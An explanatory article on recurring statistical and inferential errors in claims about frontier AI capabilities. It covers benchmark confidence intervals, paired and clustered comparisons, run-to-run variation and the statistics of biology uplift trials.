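# Recurring errors in published claims about what frontier AI models can do

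## How a test result becomes a claim about capability

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI model can or cannot do something, or that it does something better than another model or than people do. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and so do outside evaluators, researchers and journalists. Many claims about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Getting from a benchmark result to a public claim takes several steps of reasoning, and the same mistakes recur at the same steps. These mistakes also matter outside the industry, because the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

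### From items to a score

A benchmark is a set of items, each a question or task. In GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model picks one of four answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the more elaborate items in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a real bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before a human programmer resolved the issue, and edits that code. The testing software then runs checks that the model does not see. Some of these failed on the original code and should now pass, while others passed and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every check passes. Its score is the share of items it solves in a run, which is one complete pass through the benchmark.

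Testing a model requires a harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools and sets limits on retries, time and text. These limits also restrict test-time compute, the computation a model may spend on an item through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. A grader, which may be a suite of software checks, an answer key, a person or another model, then determines whether each answer counts as correct.

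Evaluators can run the same benchmark in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compares four public programs for GPQA Diamond and finds that they give the model different instructions and use different default settings for the randomness of its answers. Technical problems can also change how many items are run. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 484 as working on Epoch's own machines. Some companies that host models return error messages or cut answers short, and a harness that marks these as wrong answers lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

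### Where scores appear

Scores appear in launch posts, model reports, third-party evaluations and research papers. A launch post is the developer's announcement, such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which includes a table comparing the two models with their leading rivals. A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the longer document a developer publishes with a model. It often contains rule-out claims, which state that a model lacks a capability or stays below a stated level of it. Research papers introduce most new benchmarks and report how existing models do on them.

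Third-party evaluators run the tests themselves, but they still have to make choices that affect the results, such as how to score a refusal. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safety filters that block many questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when the filters blocked Fable 5, which happened in about 8% of its tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and ranked 2nd when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when each refusal counted as a failure.

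Both numbers are correct, but neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The higher one describes two models working together, and the lower one describes what a user gets from a filtered service. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that evaluators often present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences that presuppose a theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

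### Four claims in one launch sentence

Suppose a developer announces, "Model A scores 80% on a 500-item coding test, ahead of Model B at 77%, and can do an engineer's work." This sentence contains four claims, each of which requires the reader to accept more than the one before.

The narrowest claim is that Model A solved 400 of these 500 items. To believe it, a reader has to assume that the developer ran all 500, that Model A and not some fallback produced the answers, and that the grader marked them correctly. The claim also holds only for the harness used in the test.

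Few people care about those particular 500 items, so readers treat the score as a forecast of performance on similar items. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, because a different draw of 500 items might have suited Model A better or worse. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the average score over endless repetitions of the measurement. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions.

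The forecast also depends on the items fairly representing their kind, which is often doubtful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items solely from readily available datasets, while 7.0% relied solely on random sampling from a defined range of tasks. The forecast also depends on there being no contamination, which occurs when the model is exposed to the items or answers in training, or during the test. A model that has memorised the answers will solve the 400 items but do worse on new ones.

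The developer then compares its model's score with that of Model B, the baseline. Because both scores are uncertain, the three-point gap, which amounts to 15 items, must be larger than luck would produce. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a result can support "A beat B on this test" without supporting "A is better at such tasks." The comparison also assumes that both models were tested and scored the same way, and a difference in either setup or scoring could erase a three-point lead. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold, the part of the harness that gives a model its tools and instructions, altered GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model 85.02% on a test of command-line work, or 79.03% if tasks that needed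 help from a fallback model count as failures.

The last claim, that Model A can do an engineer's work, goes furthest beyond the test result. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes any test or real-world setting by five features: the object under study, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the coding test, the object is Model A inside one harness, the cases are self-contained tasks, and the outcome is that the checks pass. In a job, the object is a product that colleagues supervise, the cases are whatever the employer needs, and the outcome is software that other people can maintain. The conditions and the period differ as well. Inferring job performance from the test result requires separate evidence for each of these differences, and using the word "coding" for both settings does not provide it.

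METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, studied one of these changes by asking the maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated checks. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many of these proposed code changes, or PRs. The share they would accept was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. If Model A resembled the models in that study, its 80% would correspond to about 56% by the maintainers' standard. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every fix that failed the automated checks, and OpenAI's review of the benchmark found many checks that reject working fixes.

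Good evidence for each step does not guarantee the conclusion. Reynolds gives a hypothetical case from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Both findings are sound, but neither measures how often the product's search misses a decisive court ruling. If that happens on 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search again, a fifth of the finished memos are defective.

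A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result gives reasonable support to the claim that the model can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker support to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability people cite it for. A benchmark that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one, so showing that a test is flawed seldom fully answers the claims in a launch post.

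### What counts as an inferential error

An inferential error is a conclusion that the data do not support, even if the conclusion happens to be true. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its table showed the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, reports that the GPT-4 scores dated from March 2023 and that OpenAI had since released stronger versions, one of which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. Many readers nevertheless concluded that Opus was significantly better than the GPT-4 then on offer. Chan, who had used all the models, thought that Opus probably was slightly better. The table supported neither conclusion, because its GPT-4 scores were out of date.

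A 95% confidence interval will miss the true value about one time in twenty, even when a careful evaluator has made no inferential error.

Fraud differs from an inferential error because it requires someone to invent or knowingly misstate results. Chan considers outright fraud rare and finds that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct, while the headlines above them are misleading. A claim can be an inferential error whatever the motive behind it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, notes that companies and researchers may overstate abilities intentionally or unintentionally, and it recommends the same questions in both cases: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

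An incomplete report is not necessarily wrong. Perhaps Model A's developer ran the test twenty times on both models, found a consistent lead, and left all this out of the launch post. The comparison would be sound, but readers couldn't tell. The problem starts when someone guesses at what was left out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI agents, argues that when nobody has checked how well a grader's verdicts track the intended ability, evaluators should say so, rather than assume the grader is valid or make up a figure for its reliability.

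### Errors in both directions

Test results can understate a model's abilities as well as exaggerate them, sometimes within one benchmark. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found faults in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that demanded details absent from the task description. Those items, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, push scores down. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some items, which pushes scores up. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a score of 95% on this benchmark. If that score covers all 500 items, the model failed only 25, so it must have passed most of the faulty ones. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

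OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Some have checks so strict that they reject correct work, and some check so little that unfinished work passes. These faults affect scores in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

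For safety decisions, an underestimate is often more dangerous than an overestimate. A company that underestimates how much its model could help someone make a weapon may release it with too few safeguards, whereas overestimating its coding ability disappoints customers. In an early example described by Chan, OpenAI tested whether access to GPT-4 helped experts and students with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts did better with the model at all five stages, and students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as unrelated questions, applied a statistical correction that made the significance threshold for each result five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task and that the combined improvement was significant.

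A rule-out claim also depends on elicitation, testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, budget or further training. A model that fails after a weak effort may succeed after a better one. Ruling out a capability has become harder as models improve. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model stayed below the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

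The table lists the main errors in the order in which a careful reader would check for them.

| Error | What goes wrong | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few items | A writer takes a gap that the luck of the draw could produce for a real difference | Either way |
| Neglect of run-to-run variation | A writer treats one run as if a repeat would give the same score | Either way; upward if the developer publishes its best run |
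| Selective settings or results | A developer gives its own model better conditions, or shows only the benchmarks it wins | Overstates the developer's model, understates rivals |
| Contamination | The model has met the items or answers before, or finds them during the test | Overstates |
| Faulty grading | Lax graders pass bad work; strict graders fail good work | Either way |
| Weak elicitation | Testers mistake a poor attempt for the limit of the model's ability | Understates |
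| Reading a score as a broad ability | A writer claims an ability that the items do not cover | Overstates |

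## Checking whether there are enough test questions

Suppose again that Model A solves 80% of 500 coding items and Model B solves 77%. Those three numbers are nearly all a reader needs to work out whether the gap could be due to luck in the choice of items. Papers seldom include this calculation. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

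### The standard error of a score

Treat each item as a random draw from a large pool of similar items, and let p be the share of that pool the model would solve. Its result on one item is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of items solved out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

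standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of items. Since p is unknown, evaluators use the observed score instead. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. Scores from repeated large samples roughly follow a bell curve, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 3.5 points. On 30 items, the same score has a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval of ±14 points, or about 66% to 94%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n.

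### Gaps between models

When two scores come from separately drawn sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. For Models A and B this is 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 3 ± 5.1 points. The interval includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

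| Items | 95% margin on one score of 80% | 95% margin on the gap between two such scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14.3 points | ±20.2 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±11.1 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | ±5.6 | ±7.9 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±3.5 | ±5.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±3.5 |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | ±1.6 |

A rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is a gain of 6.0 ± 5.1 points. Chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the true improvement could be anywhere from about 1 point to 11. A single run over 500 items can only give scores in steps of 0.2 points, so 74.9% and 80.9% must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of items. If they are averages, the margin is a little narrower.

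These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but scores on the same items are usually correlated because both models tend to fail the hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item and then computes the standard error of those differences. The difference is zero on items that both models solve or both fail, so the standard error depends mainly on how many items only one model solves. If Model A's lead of 15 items comes from 25 that only A solved and 10 that only B solved, the lead is 3.0 ± 2.3 points, which is significant. If the counts are 45 and 30 instead, the lead is 3.0 ± 3.4 points and is not significant.

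Readers cannot tell which of these happened when a launch table gives only two percentages. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' item scores. Readers can sometimes calculate these themselves for SWE-bench Verified, because its maintainers publish item-level results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found usable files for 135 submissions.

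Miller gives an invented example in which counting wins leads to the wrong conclusion. A model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two tests out of three, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a Python test and by 2.7 on a multilingual maths test, but the confidence intervals for both leads include zero, because the Python test has only 164 questions and the multilingual test repeats the same 250 questions in ten languages.

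### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Miller recommends calculating it before running a benchmark. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

where d is the difference to detect and v is the variance of the difference on one item. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. To tell 80% from 83% without pairing, v is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.30, and n comes to about 2,600 items per model. That is more than five times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

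Comparing the models question by question reduces the number of questions needed. If the two models disagree on 15% of questions, about 1,300 are enough to detect a three-point gap. In Miller's example, which assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' question scores and no variation between runs, 969 questions are enough for the same gap. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. With one answer per question and otherwise similar assumptions, the smallest gap a test of that size would reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points, which is still far larger than the usual gap between neighbours on a leaderboard.

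### Items that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage or several variations of one template. A model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For every pair of items in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two deviations from the average score, then adds these products to the usual variance. If the model tends to get items in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With Anthropic models, Miller found that the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, but by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

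Qiu measured the effect by drawing many small tests from larger pools. When a test had 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score typically differed from its average by 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it typically differed by 9.2 points. The usual confidence interval was the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

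Tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and tasks from one project resemble each other much less than variants of a template do. For a typical submission, differences between projects account for 3.4% of the variance in results. To allow for such grouping, survey statisticians multiply the variance of the overall score by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With about 42 tasks per project and ρ at 0.034, the design effect is 2.4, which widens the margin on a score of 80% from ±3.5 to about ±5.4 points. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because a few projects supply most of the tasks. The wider margin applies to claims about Python projects in general, but not to claims about further tasks from the same 12 projects in the same proportions.

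Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two projects and resampled whole projects to get an interval, the interval contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project it never did. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier submissions instead. Ten randomly chosen submissions were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new submission to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

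### Small benchmarks

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which holds that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the interval works when a benchmark has few items. They picked a true accuracy at random between 0 and 100%, simulated results on 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, computed intervals in several ways and checked which ones contained the true accuracy. They did this for 80,000 simulated benchmarks and repeated the experiment five times.

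At 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that means they missed it about one time in 13 instead of one in 20. Smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators get by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short. The usual formula does much worse for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 30 items of a test, the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

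For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is computed from that possible accuracy rather than from the observed score. For 24 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 62.7% to 90.5%, while the usual formula gives 65.7% to 94.3%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 88.6% to 100%. The opposite case, with no correct answers, matters for claims that a model lacks a capability. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. In practice, it is nearly the same as Wilson's.

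In the simulations of small tests with grouped items or paired models, only Bayesian methods designed for those cases reached the stated coverage. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and the paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. These findings are consistent with Miller's advice for large benchmarks. At 400 correct out of 500, the endpoints of the Wilson interval and the usual one differ by about 0.2 percentage points.

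### Error bars in charts

Error bars can mislead even when the standard error is right. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo observes that AI developers who draw error bars mostly extend them one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but viewers tend to assume it is almost certain to, and they take a gap between two bars as proof of a difference. If two equally long bars just touch, two equally good models with independent scores would still differ by at least that much about 16% of the time by chance. Doubling the length of each bar gives roughly the 95% confidence interval.

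Doubling the bars makes the comparison slightly too strict instead. If two 95% intervals just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time, so a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap slightly. Calculating an interval for the gap itself avoids both problems.

Many charts don't explain their error bars. Arawjo found only one chart with labelled 95% intervals, METR's chart of task lengths. For some recent results, Anthropic wrote that it computed the bars by bootstrap sampling within problems, but it didn't say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. This method also appears to keep the set of problems fixed. If so, the bars reflect random variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems.

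### The test itself and the wider pool

A claim needs to allow for chance in the selection of test items only if it extends beyond those items, which is where NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy applies. "Model A solved 400 of these 500 items" is a count with no sampling error. "Model A would average about 80% on these 500 items" needs an allowance for variation between runs, but not for the choice of items. No allowance for item choice is needed either when the test contains every item the user cares about, such as the 60 forms that an office has to process every month. It is needed when the claim is about coding or science in general.

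NIST points out that the usual formula gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed test), because it treats differences between items as noise. In an example from Miller's work, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, so a third of the variance in a score comes from the choice of items and the rest from chance in the answers. On 500 such items, with one answer each, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalized accuracy (accuracy on all questions of that kind). With ten answers each, the standard errors are 0.6 and 1.4. Collecting more answers to each item can make the score on a fixed test as precise as needed, but it can't remove the uncertainty about questions that are not in the test.

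*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report that sets out the distinction (AI 800-3), recommends generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. Such a model predicts the chance of a correct answer from the AI system's ability and the item's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, it gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The method requires extra assumptions to narrow the intervals, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

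The analysis also showed patterns that don't appear in an average score. Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly matched how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. Asking the same questions again would therefore improve the precision of the argument score more than that of the table score.

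A related tool, *HiBayES*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is meant for tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run and evaluators have few results. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which group attempts by item, items by subject area, and areas by benchmark, and estimate the uncertainty at every level together. The institute tried it on GAIA, an agent benchmark on which AI models solved some tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that allowed for this extra variation between tasks fitted the results better than one that did not.

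### When a test finds no difference

Model A's unpaired lead over Model B, 3 ± 5.1 points, is not significant. The interval includes both an eight-point lead for A and a two-point lead for B, so the result does not show that the models are equally good. If a test has few enough questions, the difference between almost any two models will not be significant.

Evaluators who want to claim that two models are equal need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, say five points, ideally before seeing the data. They then test two hypotheses, that A is at least five points better and that A is at least five points worse. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the models are equivalent to within five points. A quicker way to run the same test is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5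 and +5. For Models A and B, the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3, so this test fails as well, and the scores establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

Showing that two models are equivalent takes many test questions. If both have a true accuracy of 80%, showing that they are within three points of each other takes about 3,000 questions per model in an unpaired comparison with 80% power. A developer who announces that a compressed, cheaper version of a model matches the original is claiming equivalence. For a safety claim, the evaluator only has to show that any increase in danger is smaller than a stated amount.

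### Trials of AI help with biology

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, and writers have often treated their null results as reassuring. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the GPT-4 study that Chan criticised, had 50 expert and 50 student participants, and half of each group had access to the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than those without it, and students 0.25 more. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. Without a correction, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

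Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction on much the same grounds as Chan. He added that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to getting five heads in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. This comparison overstates the evidence, because the same 50 experts did every task, and a GPT-4 group that happened to contain better biologists could have led on all five. His objection to the correction is still sound. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that a larger study could have found the same differences significant even with the correction.

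OpenAI had warned that 100 participants allowed it to detect only very large effects, and that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Yet it summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". Saying "at most" requires the upper end of a confidence interval, which a non-significant test does not provide.

The research group Active Site then ran a larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, and randomly assigned who could use frontier AI models as well as the internet. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI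 completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it. Whether it shows that AI makes no important difference depends on the margin:

- Forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 interval excludes a fivefold effect.
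- In a post by one of the trial's senior authors, METR (2026) gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that later trials might find. In percentage points, the 2025 interval runs from roughly −10 to +7, so it excludes that too.
- A doubling of the success rate remains possible. Even the 90% interval that an equivalence test would use reaches a ratio of about 2.2.

The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished. Its planners had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

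Other results from the trial point towards some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps are far from independent, since the same people worked through them and had to pass the early ones to reach the later ones. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit but describes a different quantity. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall result as not statistically significant but suggestive of a positive trend. That is a fair reading, but it would be wrong to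 conclude from the trial that AI does not help novices in the laboratory.

The result is also specific to models from mid-2025. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In their comparison, a 2026 model gave more accurate advice, so the upper limits from this trial may be too low for the models that novices can use now.

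## Checking how much a score changes when the test is repeated

Model A's 80% may come from a single run. If the developer repeated the test on the same 500 items, the score might be 79% or 82%, and the three-point lead over Model B might vanish or double. How far the score moves depends partly on chance in the model's answers, and also on the prompt, the company hosting the model, the machines running the test and the time limit.

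### What can move a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually draws each one at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at one task from SWE-bench Verified. The attempts matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One attempt then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

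Both attempts ran at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token. Its output can still vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the other requests they are processing at the same time. These tiny differences can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the ability being tested. One coding model in the same study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

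Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true/false test ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across items. At temperature 0, the model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. The randomness in the answers disappears, but the variance between items triples, and repeating the test can't reduce that variance.

Bjarnason and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that spacing, punctuation and the order of examples in a prompt could shift scores substantially. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that AI agents often cope well with server faults but can fail when someone rewords a request. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch AI's comparison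 of testing programs, one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Chance could explain part of that range because the test is so short.

GLM-4.6, an open model that many companies host, scored around 80% on the same test through some of them and below 40% through others. The causes included shortened replies, text limits lower than the companies advertised, and settings that were not passed to the model.

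Repeating a test averages out random variation in the answers, but it doesn't correct for a host that cuts replies short in every run. Twenty runs through that host would give a precise score that is still too low. Evaluators can only find such effects by changing the setup.

### Splitting the variance

Each item has its own probability x that the model solves it. If the model answers each of n independent items K times, the variance of its mean score is

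variance of the mean = (V_items + V_answers/K)/n

V_items is the variance of x across items, and V_answers is the average of x(1 − x), the variance of a single answer to a given item. Adding items reduces the contribution of both to the score's variance, while repeating answers to the same items reduces only the contribution of V_answers.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well agents interpret satellite images of changing land, provides figures for a worked example. Twelve models each made three passes through 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all three passes on 193 questions, in two passes on 10, in one pass on 3 and in none on 20, for an average of 88.8%. The variance of a single result is therefore 0.888 × 0.112, or 0.100. The estimate of V_answers for each question is the share of correct answers times the share of wrong ones, times 3/2 to correct for having only three answers.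 This is 1/3 for each of the 13 questions with mixed results and zero for the rest, which averages 0.019 over all 226. V_items is the remainder, about 0.080.

GPT-6 Luna averaged 40.4% and had mixed results on 100 questions. Its V_answers is 0.147 and its V_items is 0.093. The table gives the standard error for a claim about questions of this kind in general.

| Answers per question | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
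|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Repeating the test hardly helps for Opus 5.5, because its result on a given question is nearly always the same. For GPT-6 Luna, three passes remove most of the error that repetition can remove, and ten remove nearly all of it. After that, only adding new questions would make the estimate much more precise. For a claim about just these 226 questions, V_items drops out, and Luna's standard error falls from 2.6 points with one pass to 0.8 with ten.

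Repeating a test helps more when two models are compared item by item, because pairing their results removes much of the variation in item difficulty but none of the random variation in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that random variation in the answers usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of items does. On HumanEval, a Python test with 164 problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Pairing the results lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

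### Repeated runs on short mathematics tests

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, the typical distance of a run from the average. But on 30 problems, random variation in the answers can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the larger figures must be the gap between the best and worst runs.

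The paper's main results table gives standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the other models, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the model's standard deviation was 0.3 points over three runs.

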